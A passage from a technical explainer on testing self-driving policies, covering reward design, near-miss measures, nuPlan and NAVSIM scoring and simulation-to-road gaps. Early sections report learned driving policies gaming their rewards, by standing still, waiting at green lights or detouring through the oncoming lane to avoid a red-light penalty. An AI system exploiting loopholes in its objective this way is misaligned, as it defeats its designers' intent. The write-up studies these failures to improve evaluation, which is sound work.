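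Jaeger and colleagues also retrained Roach, a popular CARLA policy whose reward adds up separate terms for speed, position and direction. When they used four times as many samples for each training update, Roach's average driving score fell from 34 to 2. On many routes the car didn't drive, because standing still in the right place and facing the right way earned a good part of the reward.

In other training runs, Roach learned to wait at green lights. Its reward compares the car's speed with a desired speed, which is zero at a red light, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward while the light is red. Red lights in CARLA last much longer than green ones, so a car that waited through the green could collect this reward during the next red with no risk of a collision. In many runs this behavior eventually disappeared, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached a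 green light. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s before the light and sped up to 5 m/s after it.

Speed deviation could make this behaviour look good in a test as well. Suppose a light is red for 50 seconds of every minute, and the desired speed is 0 m/s on red and 6 m/s on green. A car that never moves has an average absolute deviation of only 1 m/s.

### A way round the red light

Sisask and colleagues found a different loophole with their Tartu policies. Their training simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across only the lane that enters the junction, and it penalizes a car for crossing that line on red. The Transformer policy sometimes moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty.

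Of 110 red-light violations by the policy that were inspected in CARLA, about 18 (16%) were of this kind. The rest probably came from a difference in definitions. The car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which was allowed in training, but CARLA also penalizes a car that hasn't fully entered the junction by then.

The training simulator does not count the detour through the oncoming lane as a violation. Collision rate, distance and speed deviation wouldn't reveal it either, because unless the car meets oncoming traffic, it has no collision, covers more distance and stays closer to its desired speed than a car that waits. The loophole was found because CARLA checks for red-light violations differently. As with the policies that preserved their CARLA score by stopping early, the fix is to change the rule, and Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through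 a junction while the light is red.

### What changing the weights does

During training, Sisask and colleagues gave each car its own collision weight, chosen at random between 0 and 1, so one policy learned to drive with many different weights. Cars with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of pairs would include such a car. Pairs in which both cars had a weight that low made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. From these figures, a pair with one such car was about 3.6 times as likely to collide as a pair with none, so a car with a higher weight can't fully make up for one with a low weight. A pair with two low-weight cars was about 13 times as likely to collide as a pair with none.

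Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, changed the reward weights for overtaking and collisions in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. To learn the new weights, they labelled pairs of recorded drives by which was more aggressive or more timid. They then trained six policies with each kind of reward and raced them from last place against 19 opponents.

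| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision penalty | Driving compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Aggressive | 2.7 | Near 0 | More collisions and more driving off the track, but no significant gain in overtaking attempts or final place |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 | Fewer collisions, less driving off the track, fewer overtaking attempts and a worse final place |

The aggressive policies took more risks for no clear benefit, perhaps because they lost as much time through contact and corner-cutting as they gained. The differences may be somewhat exaggerated because, for each reward, the team picked the versions that did best on the measures of the intended style, such as the most collisions for aggressive driving, and then reported results on those same measures.

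Giving safety more weight in training doesn't always make a car safer. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trained a policy to recover from a skid while avoiding an obstacle. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate, which the paper attributes to excessive caution. Halving the progress weight also lowered it. A car that hesitates in a skid may not complete the manoeuvre it needs to avoid a crash.

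A policy can also become more cautious with longer training, even when the reward weights stay the same. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* trained a highway policy with a reward for speed minus a penalty for collisions. After 20,000 training steps, the policy avoided collisions in 63 of 100 episodes and averaged 28.3 m/s. After 50,000 steps, it avoided them in 89 of 100 and averaged 26.8 m/s.

The paper then replaced half the reward with a language model's rating of each action, which made the policy more or less cautious depending on the model. With ratings from Gemma3-12B, the policy avoided a collision in 99 episodes but averaged only 22.6 m/s. With ratings from Qwen3-14B, it averaged 27.8 m/s but avoided a collision in only 57 episodes. Both models had the same instructions to put avoiding collisions first and keep to about 30 m/s if it was safe. Each figure appears to come from a single training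 run.

### Simpler rewards and limits on risk

Jaeger and colleagues tried to avoid setting so many weights. Their policy, also called CaRL, earns points only for completing its route. Speeding, leaving its lane or driving uncomfortably reduces the points it earns at that moment, and a collision ends the episode. They kept the extra crash penalty at 1 point so that, early in training, the policy wouldn't lose points overall by starting to drive. The reward has no term for arriving sooner, because discounting already favours it.

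With small training updates, the simple reward produced a driving score of 21, against 34 for Roach's. With larger updates, it reached 38 while Roach's fell to 2. Comparing each reward at its better update size, the simple one leads by only four points, and results varied by 3 to 7 points between training runs. The simple reward helped mainly by making it possible to train on 30 times as much data, which raised the driving score to 64.

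The reward also needed a change for nuPlan, where each simulation runs for 15 seconds even if the car completes its route sooner. Once a car had finished, it could earn no more reward, so crashing no longer reduced its total. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. They added a survival bonus, which gives 60 of the 100 available points for lasting the full 15 seconds without a serious failure. The other 40 are for the route.

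The bonus changes the result of Knox and colleagues' test. A car that stays still earns 60, while one that crashes halfway through its route and its allotted time earns just under 50. But a car that completes its route safely earns 100, so driving still has the higher expected reward unless the chance of a crash exceeds 79%.

Another approach is to set a limit on risk instead of a price for each crash. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, maximize the expected reward on the condition that the expected risk *f* stays at or below a limit *f*<sub>0</sub>. In simplified form, training works with

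$$\text{expected reward}+\lambda\,(f_0-\text{expected }f).$$

The multiplier λ acts like a crash penalty that adjusts itself. In the usual version of this method, it rises while the risk is above the limit and falls while the risk is below it, much like the gradually increasing penalty that Knox and colleagues suggested. The designer chooses an acceptable level of risk directly instead of guessing which penalty will produce it.

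The limit is only as good as the measure of risk. Hu and colleagues calculate *f* from a learned model's prediction of danger and its uncertainty, so a policy could stay within the limit and still crash in situations that the model misjudges. They also note that methods of this type often fail to eliminate violations. As violations become rarer, the policy has fewer of them to learn from.

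## Which other measurements and combined scores show what the three numbers miss?

A collision rate misses most close calls because they don't end in a crash. A tester can detect them by measuring how near each encounter came to a collision. Researchers have proposed dozens of these near-miss measures, and three common ones require little more than measurements of distance, speed and time.

### Three near-miss measures and one cut-in

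Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current speed and direction. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving at it. The required deceleration is the steady braking that would just prevent a crash. For a follower at speed *v<sub>F</sub>* that is a gap *g* behind a leader at speed *v<sub>L</sub>*,

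$$\text{TTC}=\frac{g}{v_F-v_L},\qquad \text{PET}=t_{\text{second arrives}}-t_{\text{first leaves}},\qquad b_{\text{req}}=\frac{(v_F-v_L)^2}{2g}.$$

If the follower isn't faster than the leader, TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. The third formula comes from the distance the follower gains on the leader while braking. At braking rate *b*, it gains (*v<sub>F</sub>* − *v<sub>L</sub>*)²/2*b* before the speeds match, and that distance has to fit into the gap.

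In a cut-in, for example, the ego vehicle might merge at 10 m/s, 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s whose driver needs a second to react.

| Moment | Gap (m) | TTC (s) | Required deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle merges | 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The driver behind starts to brake | 3 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

The PET is 0.53 seconds, because the car behind takes 8/15 of a second to reach the spot that the ego vehicle's rear bumper just left. TTC and required deceleration make the manoeuvre look fairly mild at the moment of the merge, but a second later both indicate an emergency. A tester should therefore record the worst value in the whole encounter.

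If the ego vehicle takes the same gap at 15 m/s, TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero, but PET is still 0.53 seconds. The first two measures depend on closing speed, so they can't detect a car that tailgates at a steady distance. They can also miss a car that passes half a second behind a pedestrian, because if both keep moving steadily, they never collide and TTC stays infinite.

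TTC can also flag ordinary driving as dangerous. Suppose a car brakes at a moderate 3 m/s² and stops 2 metres behind a queue. Its TTC falls to 1.15 seconds shortly before it stops. This would count as a near miss under the 1.5-second threshold used in some studies, but not under a 1-second threshold.

Near-miss measures depend on the simulated traffic as much as collisions do. In the 8-metre cut-in, an IDM car that brakes at 2 m/s² with no reaction time keeps its TTC above 1.3 seconds, while a human driver's would fall to 0.6 seconds or less. The same merge could therefore pass a test with a 1-second TTC threshold in IDM traffic.

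### Do the alarms come before crashes?

A near-miss measure is useful as a warning if it reacts before crashes and stays quiet otherwise. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, tested three measures in this way. Besides TTC, they chose two that simulate an attempt to escape:

- **PCM** assumes that the other cars keep their speed and heading, and calculates how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake or swerve.
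- **MPrISM** assumes that one other car does its worst to cause a crash while the ego vehicle does its best to avoid one.

The team simulated 5,050 trips of 400 metres on a straight three-lane highway, 50 of which ended in a crash. At every moment of a trip, they knew what the other cars would do next, so they could search for a combination of steering and braking that would have kept the ego vehicle safe. If no such combination existed, a crash had become unavoidable, and a good measure should have given an alarm by then. On trips without a crash, they counted every alarm as false.

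Yan and colleagues report recall, the share of dangerous moments in which a measure raised an alarm, and precision, the share of alarms that were correct. They plot both as curves because each changes with the alarm threshold. MPrISM had the highest recall, but its precision was generally lower than that of PCM and TTC. PCM had the best precision, and it detected more dangerous moments than TTC at a similar precision. Recall generally fell when they required alarms half a second or a full second earlier.

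Individual encounters show why the measures fail. The first four in this table are simulated, and the last is a real crash that a roadside system recorded in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

| Encounter | Crash? | TTC | PCM | MPrISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle overtakes a car in the next lane | No | Quiet | Quiet | False alarm |
| Another car moves into the lane beside the ego vehicle | No | Quiet | Quiet | False alarm |
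| Another car cuts in | Yes | Missed | Missed | Alarm |
| Both cars move into the same lane | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Another car enters a roundabout without yielding | Yes | Missed | 0.5 s early | 0.7 s early |

The version of TTC in this test considers only a car ahead in the same lane, so it doesn't cover vehicles approaching from the side. Angled impacts and sideswipes made up just over half of the simulated crashes. MPrISM gives false alarms mainly because it assumes worst-case behavior from every nearby driver. It also represents each car as a circle, so it missed two cars that were already overlapping at the corners.

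The precision figures don't apply to other tests, because precision depends on how common crashes are. These trips contain one crash per 40 kilometres, far more than ordinary driving does. A measure that flags 90% of trips with a crash and 5% of the others would flag 45 trips correctly and 250 wrongly in this set, for a precision of 15%. If only one trip in 10,000 ended in a crash, the same measure would have a precision of about 0.2%.

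The definition of a false alarm also suits a warning system better than a test of driving style. If the ego vehicle cuts in and the other driver brakes just in time to avoid a crash, an alarm counts as false. A tester looking for aggressive driving would want that alarm. Yan and colleagues excluded near misses from their definition of danger because they found no objective way to identify them.

### Thirty-three measures, several verdicts

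The choice of safety measure can determine the result. Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, compared 33 measures published between 1967 and 2022, some of them in several versions. They used two sets of recordings of one car following another. One set came from ordinary driving on German highways, and the other came from test-track runs designed to bring cars close to a crash.

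The measures have different units, so the team compared their rankings. For two recorded moments, they checked whether both measures ranked the same one as riskier. For measures that only label a moment safe or unsafe, they compared the labels. An agreement of 1 means two measures always agree, and 0 means they never do. The average agreement over all pairs of measures was 0.650.

| Type of measure | Ordinary highway driving | Near-crash tests |
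|---|---|---|
| Graded, compared moment by moment | 0.516 | 0.663 |
| Safe or unsafe | 0.734 | 0.924 |

Two unrelated rankings without ties would agree half the time, so 0.516 is barely above chance. The measures agree much more on whether a near-crash is dangerous than on which of two ordinary moments is riskier. They are therefore more reliable for finding serious conflicts than for grading everyday driving.

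Which car was worst also depended on the measure. Of the five test-track cars with enough data, car 7 had the highest collision rate, but car 5 spent the most time with a time to collision below 3 seconds (20.3% of the time, compared with 16.5% for car 7). Car 6 did worst on a third measure, which estimates how likely a car is to leave a set of states considered safe.

Some of the disagreement comes from assumptions that don't fit the traffic. One measure, from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, classified every moment above 60 km/h with a car ahead as unsafe, which covers a large part of highway driving. Another assumed a response time of 1.9 seconds and also greatly overstated the danger at high speed. In one test-track run without a collision, MPrISM predicted a crash because it assumed the lead car might brake at 6 m/s², but that car never braked harder than 1 m/s².

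PET was not among the 33. It can only be calculated when the two vehicles' paths cross, and Singh and colleagues note that their recordings don't always contain a crossing point. A tester who wants to cover both merges and junctions will need at least two measures, and should choose them and their thresholds before seeing any results.

### Comparing the policy with human drivers

Another approach is to check whether the policy drives like a human. Suppose human drivers on a road split their time equally among headways of 1, 2 and 3 seconds, while a policy splits its time equally among 0.4, 2 and 3.6 seconds. Both have a mean and median headway of 2 seconds, but the policy tailgates a third of the time.

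A tester can compare the whole distributions by sorting both sets of values and averaging the differences between them:

$$W=\int_0^1 \bigl|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\bigr|\,du.$$

Here *F*⁻¹(*u*) is the headway that the policy stays below for a fraction *u* of the time, and *G*⁻¹(*u*) is the same for human drivers. In the example, the differences are 0.6, 0 and 0.6 seconds, so *W* is 0.4 seconds. The same calculation works for speed. The policy and the human drivers should face the same roads and traffic, since a policy tested in a traffic jam will not match people driving on an open road.

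Human driving data also need checking, because they can include automated cars. Many researchers use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo's cars recorded. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) describes it as a broad but uneven snapshot of automated driving, since every scene includes the Waymo car alongside other traffic. A tester who wants human headways needs to exclude the Waymo cars. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* used the Waymo cars' own paths as demonstrations, so its policy may have learned to drive partly like a Waymo car.

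The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition for simulated road users, combines many comparisons of simulated and recorded behaviour into one realism score between 0 and 1. It estimates how likely the recorded behaviour in each scene would be among many simulated versions of that scene. The comparisons cover movement (such as speed and acceleration), interaction (such as distance to other road users) and position on the road.

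A high realism score doesn't guarantee safe driving. *Human-like autonomy* compared its two self-play policies with SMART, a network that imitates recorded driving. The collision and progress figures come from log replay.

| Policy | Realism | All collisions (%) | At-fault collisions (%) | Route progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, trained on 52 days of driving | 0.755 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 88.5 |
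| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.725 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 |
| Self-play without human data | 0.680 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 100.0 |

SMART was the most realistic but collided more than twice as often as the policy that scored 0.725. The gap widened when each policy controlled all the vehicles, with collision rates of 6.1% for SMART and 0.2% for the other policy. However, the realism score did distinguish between the two self-play policies, whose collision-free completion scores were almost identical. The one without human data drove very fast, and its realism score was clearly lower.

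Collisions are rare even for a poor policy, so a score that averages many features over many scenes may hardly change when the number of collisions doubles. Realistic driving can also include human faults. A policy that perfectly copied the drivers on the Nanjing expressway would follow too closely to stop safely in about a seventh of its frames.

### How nuPlan and NAVSIM build their scores

The planning benchmarks nuPlan and NAVSIM combine safety, progress and comfort into one score per scene. Both take a weighted average of some terms, so a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. They then multiply this average by the remaining terms, so a zero in any of those makes the whole score zero.

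Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, the documentation of nuPlan's software, sets out the rules for closed-loop tests. With each term between 0 and 1, the score for a scene is

$$\text{nuPlan}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{MP}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+4\,\text{SC}+2\,\text{C}}{16}.$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, DDC for not driving against the traffic, and MP for making at least minimal progress. EP is the amount of progress, SC is compliance with the speed limit and C is comfort. (Motional's table also lists a weight of 5 for driving direction, but its explanation treats the term as a multiplier.)

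Wang and colleagues give the formulas for NAVSIM. The first version uses fewer terms:

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

The second version's score, EPDMS, adds traffic lights, lane keeping and a second comfort term.

| Term | nuPlan | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | Multiplies | Multiplies | Multiplies |
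| Leaving the drivable area | Multiplies | Multiplies | Multiplies |
| Driving against the traffic | Multiplies | Not included | Multiplies |
| Running a red light | Not included | Not included | Multiplies |
| Minimal progress | Multiplies | Not included | Not included |
| Progress | 5 of 16 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 16 |
| Time to collision | 5 of 16 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 16 |
| Speed limit | 4 of 16 | Not included | Not included |
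| Comfort | 2 of 16 | 2 of 12 | 4 of 16, in two terms |
| Lane keeping | Not included | Not included | 2 of 16 |

**Progress.** nuPlan measures progress relative to the human driver's and caps the ratio at 1. If the ratio is below 0.2, the whole score is zero. According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), NAVSIM v1 instead compares the policy's progress with that of PDM, the rule-based planner, which receives perfect information about the scene. PDM can't change lanes, so matching its progress may not be very demanding where a lane change would help.

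nuPlan calculates **time to collision** (TTC) by projecting the outlines of the vehicles forward for up to 3 seconds at their present speed and heading. The term is 0 if the TTC drops below 0.95 seconds at any moment, and 1 otherwise. Because it uses outlines, it also covers crossing traffic, which the simpler TTC in the Michigan test missed. It leaves out cars behind the ego vehicle, so a driver who has to brake after the ego vehicle cuts in doesn't affect it.

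**Comfort** is another all-or-nothing term in nuPlan. It drops to 0 if the car brakes harder than 4.05 m/s², accelerates harder than 2.40 m/s² or exceeds any of several limits on turning and jerk. Motional derived the limits from recorded expert driving. An emergency stop that saves a pedestrian therefore loses the same two points out of 16 as jerky driving on an empty road.

NAVSIM v2 also excuses some violations. According to *PriorEye* (2026), if the human driver scored 0 on a term in the same scene, the policy gets 1 on that term. This is reasonable when both had to cross a line to pass a parked van. But the rule applies whatever the reason for the violation, so if the human left the drivable area at one point, a policy that leaves it somewhere else for no good reason also gets 1.

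Comparisons between papers also depend on how the scores were calculated. *MomADv2* (2026) explains that NAVSIM v2 tests the policy first in the original scene and then in artificial follow-up scenes, and multiplies the two results, so scores of 0.9 in both stages become 0.81. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates scores calculated before and after a correction to the code that excuses human violations, because the two aren't the same measure.

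BehaviorBench uses the same structure with different priorities. For drives that don't fail outright, Distelzweig and colleagues give lane alignment a weight of 0.5, centring in the lane 0.3 and comfort 0.2. No term covers gaps or time to collision, so a car that tailgates can still get the maximum score.

### A hesitant drive and a pushy drive

In a hypothetical example, two policies drive through a busy junction and are scored with nuPlan's formula. The human driver in the recording covered 100 metres. One policy is hesitant. It waits for a much larger gap and covers only 40 metres, but drives smoothly and within the speed limit. The other is pushy. It covers 100 metres, exceeds the speed limit by an average of 0.5 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², and its time to collision (TTC) falls as low as 0.8 seconds. Neither policy collides.

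The speed term is 1 minus the average excess divided by 2.23 m/s, which gives the pushy drive 0.78.

| Term | Weight | Hesitant | Pushy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Progress | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Speed limit | 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Comfort | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.81** | **0.51** |

The hesitant drive scores clearly higher only because the pushy car's TTC fell to 0.8 seconds at one moment. If its lowest TTC had been 1.0 seconds, its TTC term would have been 1 and its score 0.82, slightly above the hesitant drive's.

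The score also drops sharply when a car makes too little progress. A car that covers 20 metres scores 0.75, and one that covers 19 scores zero. Above that threshold, hesitation lowers the score only modestly. On average over many scenes, a policy that causes a crash in 18% of them and drives perfectly in the rest would score higher than one that covers only 20 metres in every scene.

A car that tailgates at a steady speed and keeps to the speed limit gets the highest score, 1, because it makes full progress and its time to collision (TTC) is infinite as long as the car ahead doesn't slow down.

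### Agreement with closed-loop results

NAVSIM takes much less compute than a full simulation because the policy plans only once for each scene. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version as an open-loop test because the policy gets no feedback and the traffic doesn't react. The score is useful only if it predicts what happens when the policy keeps driving.

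*NAVSIM* (2024) compared PDMS with nuPlan's closed-loop score across a range of planners. PDMS consistently tracked the closed-loop results better than nuPlan's own open-loop score, which measures distance from the human driver's path. Shortening the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4 improved the match, and replacing log replay with IDM traffic made little difference. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the two-stage test in NAVSIM's second version correlates strongly with the results of 8-second closed-loop runs, particularly for learned planners. Average distance from the human driver's path had almost no correlation with those closed-loop results.

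Some of this agreement is unsurprising because both studies use nuPlan's closed-loop score, which shares most of its terms and weights with NAVSIM's. A planner that does well on the shared terms will tend to do well on both scores.

Wang and colleagues compared PDMS with Bench2Drive's driving score, which is a harder test because Bench2Drive uses a different simulator, longer drives and a different scoring method. For the eight planners with published results on both benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. With only eight planners, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. In a separate set of seven planners, average distance from the human's path had no significant correlation with the driving score.

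Progress was the individual term most correlated with the driving score (0.83), and at-fault collisions were the least (0.45). The lower correlation doesn't mean collisions are unimportant, because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that term, which left little difference between them, and the intervals around the two correlations overlap widely. Wang and colleagues also found that multiplying just three terms (collisions, drivable area and progress) predicted the planners' order as well as the full formula.

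One planner, SafeDrive, had the best results on collisions, drivable area and TTC. It came third in NAVSIM but fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which would bring penalties for driving slowly and exceeding time limits. But they compared scores under Bench2Drive's newer protocol, which leaves slow driving out of the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than two of the planners that overtook it in Bench2Drive. Chance may have contributed to the drop, since Wang and colleagues say scores vary by about five points between runs of the same model.

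### Scores built on human judgement

Since 2025, some benchmarks have used human ratings to catch what fixed rules miss. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult situations, trained raters picked three paths for each scene. They scored each path from 0 to 10, starting at 10 and deducting points for problems in five aspects of driving. They included mediocre and unsafe paths so that the scores would show the limits of acceptable driving.

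The rater feedback score evaluates a policy indirectly, by how closely its planned path resembles three rated paths and how highly those paths were rated, as *NoRD* (2026) explains. A sensible manoeuvre that none of the three paths contains can therefore score badly. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) adds that the final score is an average over eleven categories of scene, which gives a rare category as much influence as a common one.

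The leading results are close together. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* lists scores of 7.84 and 7.856 among the ten best published methods, and *NoRD* lists one of 7.986. If scores across the 1,505 test scenes had a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error on each average would be about 0.1, several times the gap between 7.84 and 7.856.

Other researchers use human preferences to test the scoring formulas. *DriveCritic* (2025) argues that EPDMS ignores context because it applies the same rules in every situation. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses pairs of paths from DriveCritic and counts how often a formula gives the higher score to the path that people prefer. The language model GPT-4 chose the preferred path in each pair, and people then checked its choices. The DriveJudge team also removed ambiguous pairs, which left 862. Both steps probably make the formulas' agreement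 with human preferences look higher than it would if people judged all the pairs from scratch.

Both the Waymo benchmark and these comparisons evaluate a planned path before any other driver has responded to it. Human ratings of whole closed-loop drives would be better for spotting a car that blocks a junction or forces its way into a queue.

### One number or several?

A competition needs a single ranking, and a combined score provides one. Fixing the formula in advance also prevents teams from choosing a metric after seeing the results, which is a real danger in a field with 95 different metrics. If a new policy is compared with an equally good existing one on ten independent measures, it will almost certainly lead on at least one, and there is a 22% chance that at least one lead will be statistically significant.

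The drawback is that a combined score hides the trade-offs behind it. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, use two scores that are about as simple as possible:

$$\text{SRC}=\text{RC}_{\text{ordinary}}\,(1-\text{CR}_{\text{critical}}),\qquad \text{JSR}=(1-\text{CR}_{\text{ordinary}})(1-\text{CR}_{\text{critical}}).$$

RC is route completion and CR is the share of episodes with a collision, measured in ordinary scenes or in scenes with a sudden hazard. A policy that completes 90% of its routes but crashes in half the hazardous scenes has an SRC of 0.45, the same as one that completes 50% and crashes in a tenth of them. Few people would consider these policies equally good, and which is better depends on what the tester needs. The second score has no term for progress, so a parked car does well unless something hits it.

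A formula with more terms needs weights, and small changes to them can alter the ranking. In the junction example with a lowest TTC of 1.0 seconds, the pushy drive scores 0.82 and the hesitant drive 0.81. If the weight of progress were 4 instead of 5, the hesitant drive would lead by 0.84 to 0.81. Motional's documentation doesn't base the weight of 5 on any estimate of the harm from delay or danger.

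Publishing every term alongside the combined score solves much of this problem, and Wang and colleagues recommend it. If one policy is at least as good as another on every term, no choice of positive weights can reverse their order, so the combined score is safe to use. Otherwise the ranking reflects a judgement about how much risk a given amount of progress is worth, which readers should be able to make themselves. The tester should still name the main measures before running the test, because a long list of results makes cherry-picking easier.

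Reporting measurements separately only helps if the right ones are included. For example, none of the terms in nuPlan or NAVSIM would show whether the autonomous car steadily tailgates or whether the driver behind it brakes.

### Matching each failure to a measurement

| Failure | Measurement that detects it | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | Waiting time and size of refused gaps at each junction or merge, compared with human drivers | A blocked view or slow acceleration can justify a longer wait |
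| Blocking | Blocked events per kilometre, and the delay to vehicles behind compared with a rerun without the ego vehicle | In log replay, the cars behind don't wait, so there is no delay to measure |
| Tailgating | Share of driving time with a time headway below 0.9 seconds | Another car that cuts in can shorten the headway for a few seconds |
| Forced braking | Hardest braking by the car behind after each merge or lane change | In log replay nobody brakes, so the tester has to use the required deceleration |
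| Severe impact | Number of impacts with a delta-v above 15 mph, calculated for everyone involved | With few crashes, the share of severe ones is very imprecise |

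## Do simulated scores predict how a policy drives on real roads?

Simulated crash rates can be higher or lower than real ones, and they can also rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose that, per million kilometres on real roads, policy A has 2 crashes from bad planning and 8 from misreading camera images, while policy B has 4 and 1. A simulator that gives both policies the exact positions of other cars removes the camera-related crashes, so the simulated rates are 2 for A and 4 for B. A looks safer, although its real rate is 10 and B's is 5. A simulator that instead missed half of every policy's crashes would still rank the policies correctly. That is good enough for choosing between two policies, but not for deciding whether either can drive without a human.

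Checking whether a simulator ranks policies in the same order as real driving takes more policies than most experiments have. A simulator whose ranking was unrelated to real driving would still put three policies in the right order one time in six, and five policies one time in 120.

### Small cars in three settings

Beerwerth and colleagues ran the same policies in three settings. The first is a simple simulation in which steering and speed commands take effect immediately and without error. The second is a "digital twin", a more detailed simulation with imperfect sensors and motors and a vehicle model fitted to recordings of the real cars. The third is the physical lab, where 1:18-scale cars get their positions from a ceiling camera with some delay.

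Each setting had 27 runs, with three cars in each run. The team trained three policies from different random seeds and ran each policy three times from each of three starting arrangements.

| | Simulation | Digital twin | Physical lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between cars per 100 m | 0.37 | 2.10 | 4.49 |
| Approximate collisions in all 27 runs | 4 | 24 | 48 |
| Average speed (m/s) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
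| Metres driven partly outside the lane, per 100 m | 46.0 | 38.8 | 41.1 |

The collision rate was twelve times as high in the lab as in the simple simulation, but average speed was only 4% lower. Lane keeping was slightly better in the lab because the lab, like the twin, has an extra controller that smooths the policy's commands. So no single correction factor would convert these simulated scores into physical ones.

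If the runs are independent, the rise in collisions from the simple simulation to the lab is more than three standard errors. The rise from the twin to the lab is less than two, so chance could account for some of it. The small cars drive below 2 m/s and don't reproduce the dynamics of full-size ones. All three policies came from the same training method, so the experiment shows how much a collision rate can change but not whether a simulator ranks different methods correctly.

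### Autoware at Mcity

The two headline results for the Autoware driving system in the abstract of *Behavioral Safety Assessment* both come from simulation, although the abstract mentions simulation and a physical test track together. Autoware passed 6 of 14 scenarios and crashed 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, or about once every 535 kilometres.

The crash rate is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. It is based on about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The simulation oversampled dangerous behaviour, and the results were then reweighted to correct for this.

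The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, very close to the 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's crash records. The team had adjusted how often simulated drivers stop paying attention to make the crash statistics match. The agreement therefore shows that the adjustment worked, but it is little evidence that the crash rate for Autoware is correct.

For the physical test, the team installed Autoware in a Lincoln and ran it on the real track among virtual cars. They saw a variety of crashes, consistent with the simulation, but didn't calculate a crash rate. In both settings, they switched off Autoware's perception software and gave it the true positions of other vehicles. The physical test therefore didn't show how Autoware would handle real drivers or errors in its own perception.

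The team also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving, using a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. It passed all ten runs, in two scenarios that Autoware had failed in simulation. Nobody ran the Tesla software in the simulator, so these runs don't test the simulator's accuracy. Ten passes are also consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

Autoware's crash rate leaves out runs in which the software or the simulator behaved abnormally, such as when the car got stuck. In one case, Autoware planned a path around a car that had edged into a roundabout but then stayed where it was, because of a bug its developers later fixed. Autoware also stopped in a junction on a green light because it expected a car facing a red light to keep going. Both failures would block traffic on a public road, but neither adds to a crash rate.

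### Where the gap comes from

The first difference between a simulator and a road is sensing. If a real car travelling at 15 m/s takes half a second longer to detect a hazard than the simulated car does, it travels another 7.5 metres before it brakes. Sensor errors also tend to occur together, because low sun or fog can affect a camera for a whole drive.

A real vehicle has delays in its brakes, steering and computers, and its grip varies with the road and tyres. In the Mobility Lab, similar delays and noise caused many more collisions, although the policy was unchanged.

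Human behaviour is harder to measure. The car-following and lane-changing formulas behind the Mcity traffic describe driving without crashes, so the team had to add human error separately. Older traffic recordings also can't show how people will adapt to automated cars.

These differences don't all make simulated scores too good. Exact object positions hide crashes, while log replay adds some that real drivers would avoid.

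### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tests its software in simulation against a model of a human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), written entirely by people who worked for Waymo, describes the method.

Each scenario begins with another road user doing something surprising, such as running a red light. Waymo builds most scenarios from sensor data that it recorded on a test track, and creates artificial sensor data for those that are too dangerous or impractical to stage. It then simulates the scenario twice, once with its own software and once with the model driver, who is sober and already looking at the hazard. The model driver's response time is a straight-line function of how long the surprising event takes to unfold, *r*:

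$$t_{\text{response}}=a+b\,r.$$

Waymo fitted the line to recordings of human drivers. Lowering *a* makes the model driver react faster and the test stricter, and Waymo uses a lower value for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. The model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, whereas a real driver has to choose one without knowing how the others would turn out.

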